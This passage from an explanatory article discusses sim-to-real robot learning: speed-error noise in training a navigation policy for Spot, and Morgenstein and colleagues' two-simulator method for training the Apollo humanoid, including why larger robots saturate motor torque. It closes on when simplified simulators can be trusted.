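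The researchers added some realism to the cruder simulator. They recorded 6,000 differences between the speed they commanded and the speed Spot reached, and added random errors of the same size during training. Success stayed at 100%, and path efficiency (SPL) rose from about 83% to 88–89%. So the useful detail was about the speeds the policy controlled, and a few thousand measurements were enough to supply it.

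The missing legs did little harm because Spot's own controller chose every footstep, so the policy could not learn a gait that relied on false contact physics. The earlier Habitat agents that slid along walls also trained with simplified movement, but their simplification rewarded them for driving into obstacles. In the simulator of Truong and colleagues, a robot that would have hit something stayed where it was. The team does not extend its conclusion to tasks such as dexterous manipulation or low-level walking control, for which it considers high-fidelity simulators essential.

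### Realism as an obstacle to learning

Morgenstein and colleagues work on walking control, and they argue that realism can get in the way even there. Part of their complaint is that a team spends months measuring friction, delays and inertia and tuning one simulator to match, but the settings may not carry over to another physics engine. The team is then tied to the simulator it started with, however limited that simulator is for research.

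Their other argument concerns large robots. Reinforcement learning begins with random commands to the joints, and the motor pushes back against an error in angle in proportion to its position gain K_p. If a designer enlarges a robot by a factor c in every direction, its mass m grows as c³ and its limbs' length L as c. The gain needed to hold it up against gravity then grows as

K_p ∝ mL ∝ c⁴

while the greatest torque of the motors grows only as their volume, c³. The same random command therefore uses c times as large a share of the available torque. A command that takes 60% of it in a small robot would need 120% in one twice the size, which is more than the motor can deliver. Once the motors are at their limits, different commands produce the same movement and the policy learns little from trying them. Lower gains make learning easier but do not match the real robot.

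Morgenstein and colleagues use two simulators to train Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. The first is deliberately idealised, with low gains, no joint friction, no delay, and no limits on torque or speed. While a policy learns to walk there, another network learns to predict the robot's next posture. A new policy then trains in the second simulator, which is carefully validated, and is rewarded for following the predicted postures. The new policy runs on the real robot.

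The paper gives no success rates and no comparison with ordinary training, so it shows only that the procedure can work. Policies must pass through a validated simulator, which restores friction and motor limits, before they reach the robot, so the paper does not support sending them there straight from an idealised simulator. A movement that needs impossible torque should fail in the validated simulator. However, neither simulator would test an assumption that both share, such as a flat floor.

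Leaving a detail out of a simulator is safe only if the solution cannot benefit from the omission, and that depends on what the optimiser is allowed to change. Neither example therefore shows that crude simulators are safe in general. Suppose an engineer uses the flat-road simulator to choose the gear ratios of a car whose suspension is already fixed. At a given speed, the missing bumps would affect every candidate about equally, so the ranking would hold. If the engineer later lets the optimiser choose the suspension as well, the same simulator becomes unsafe.
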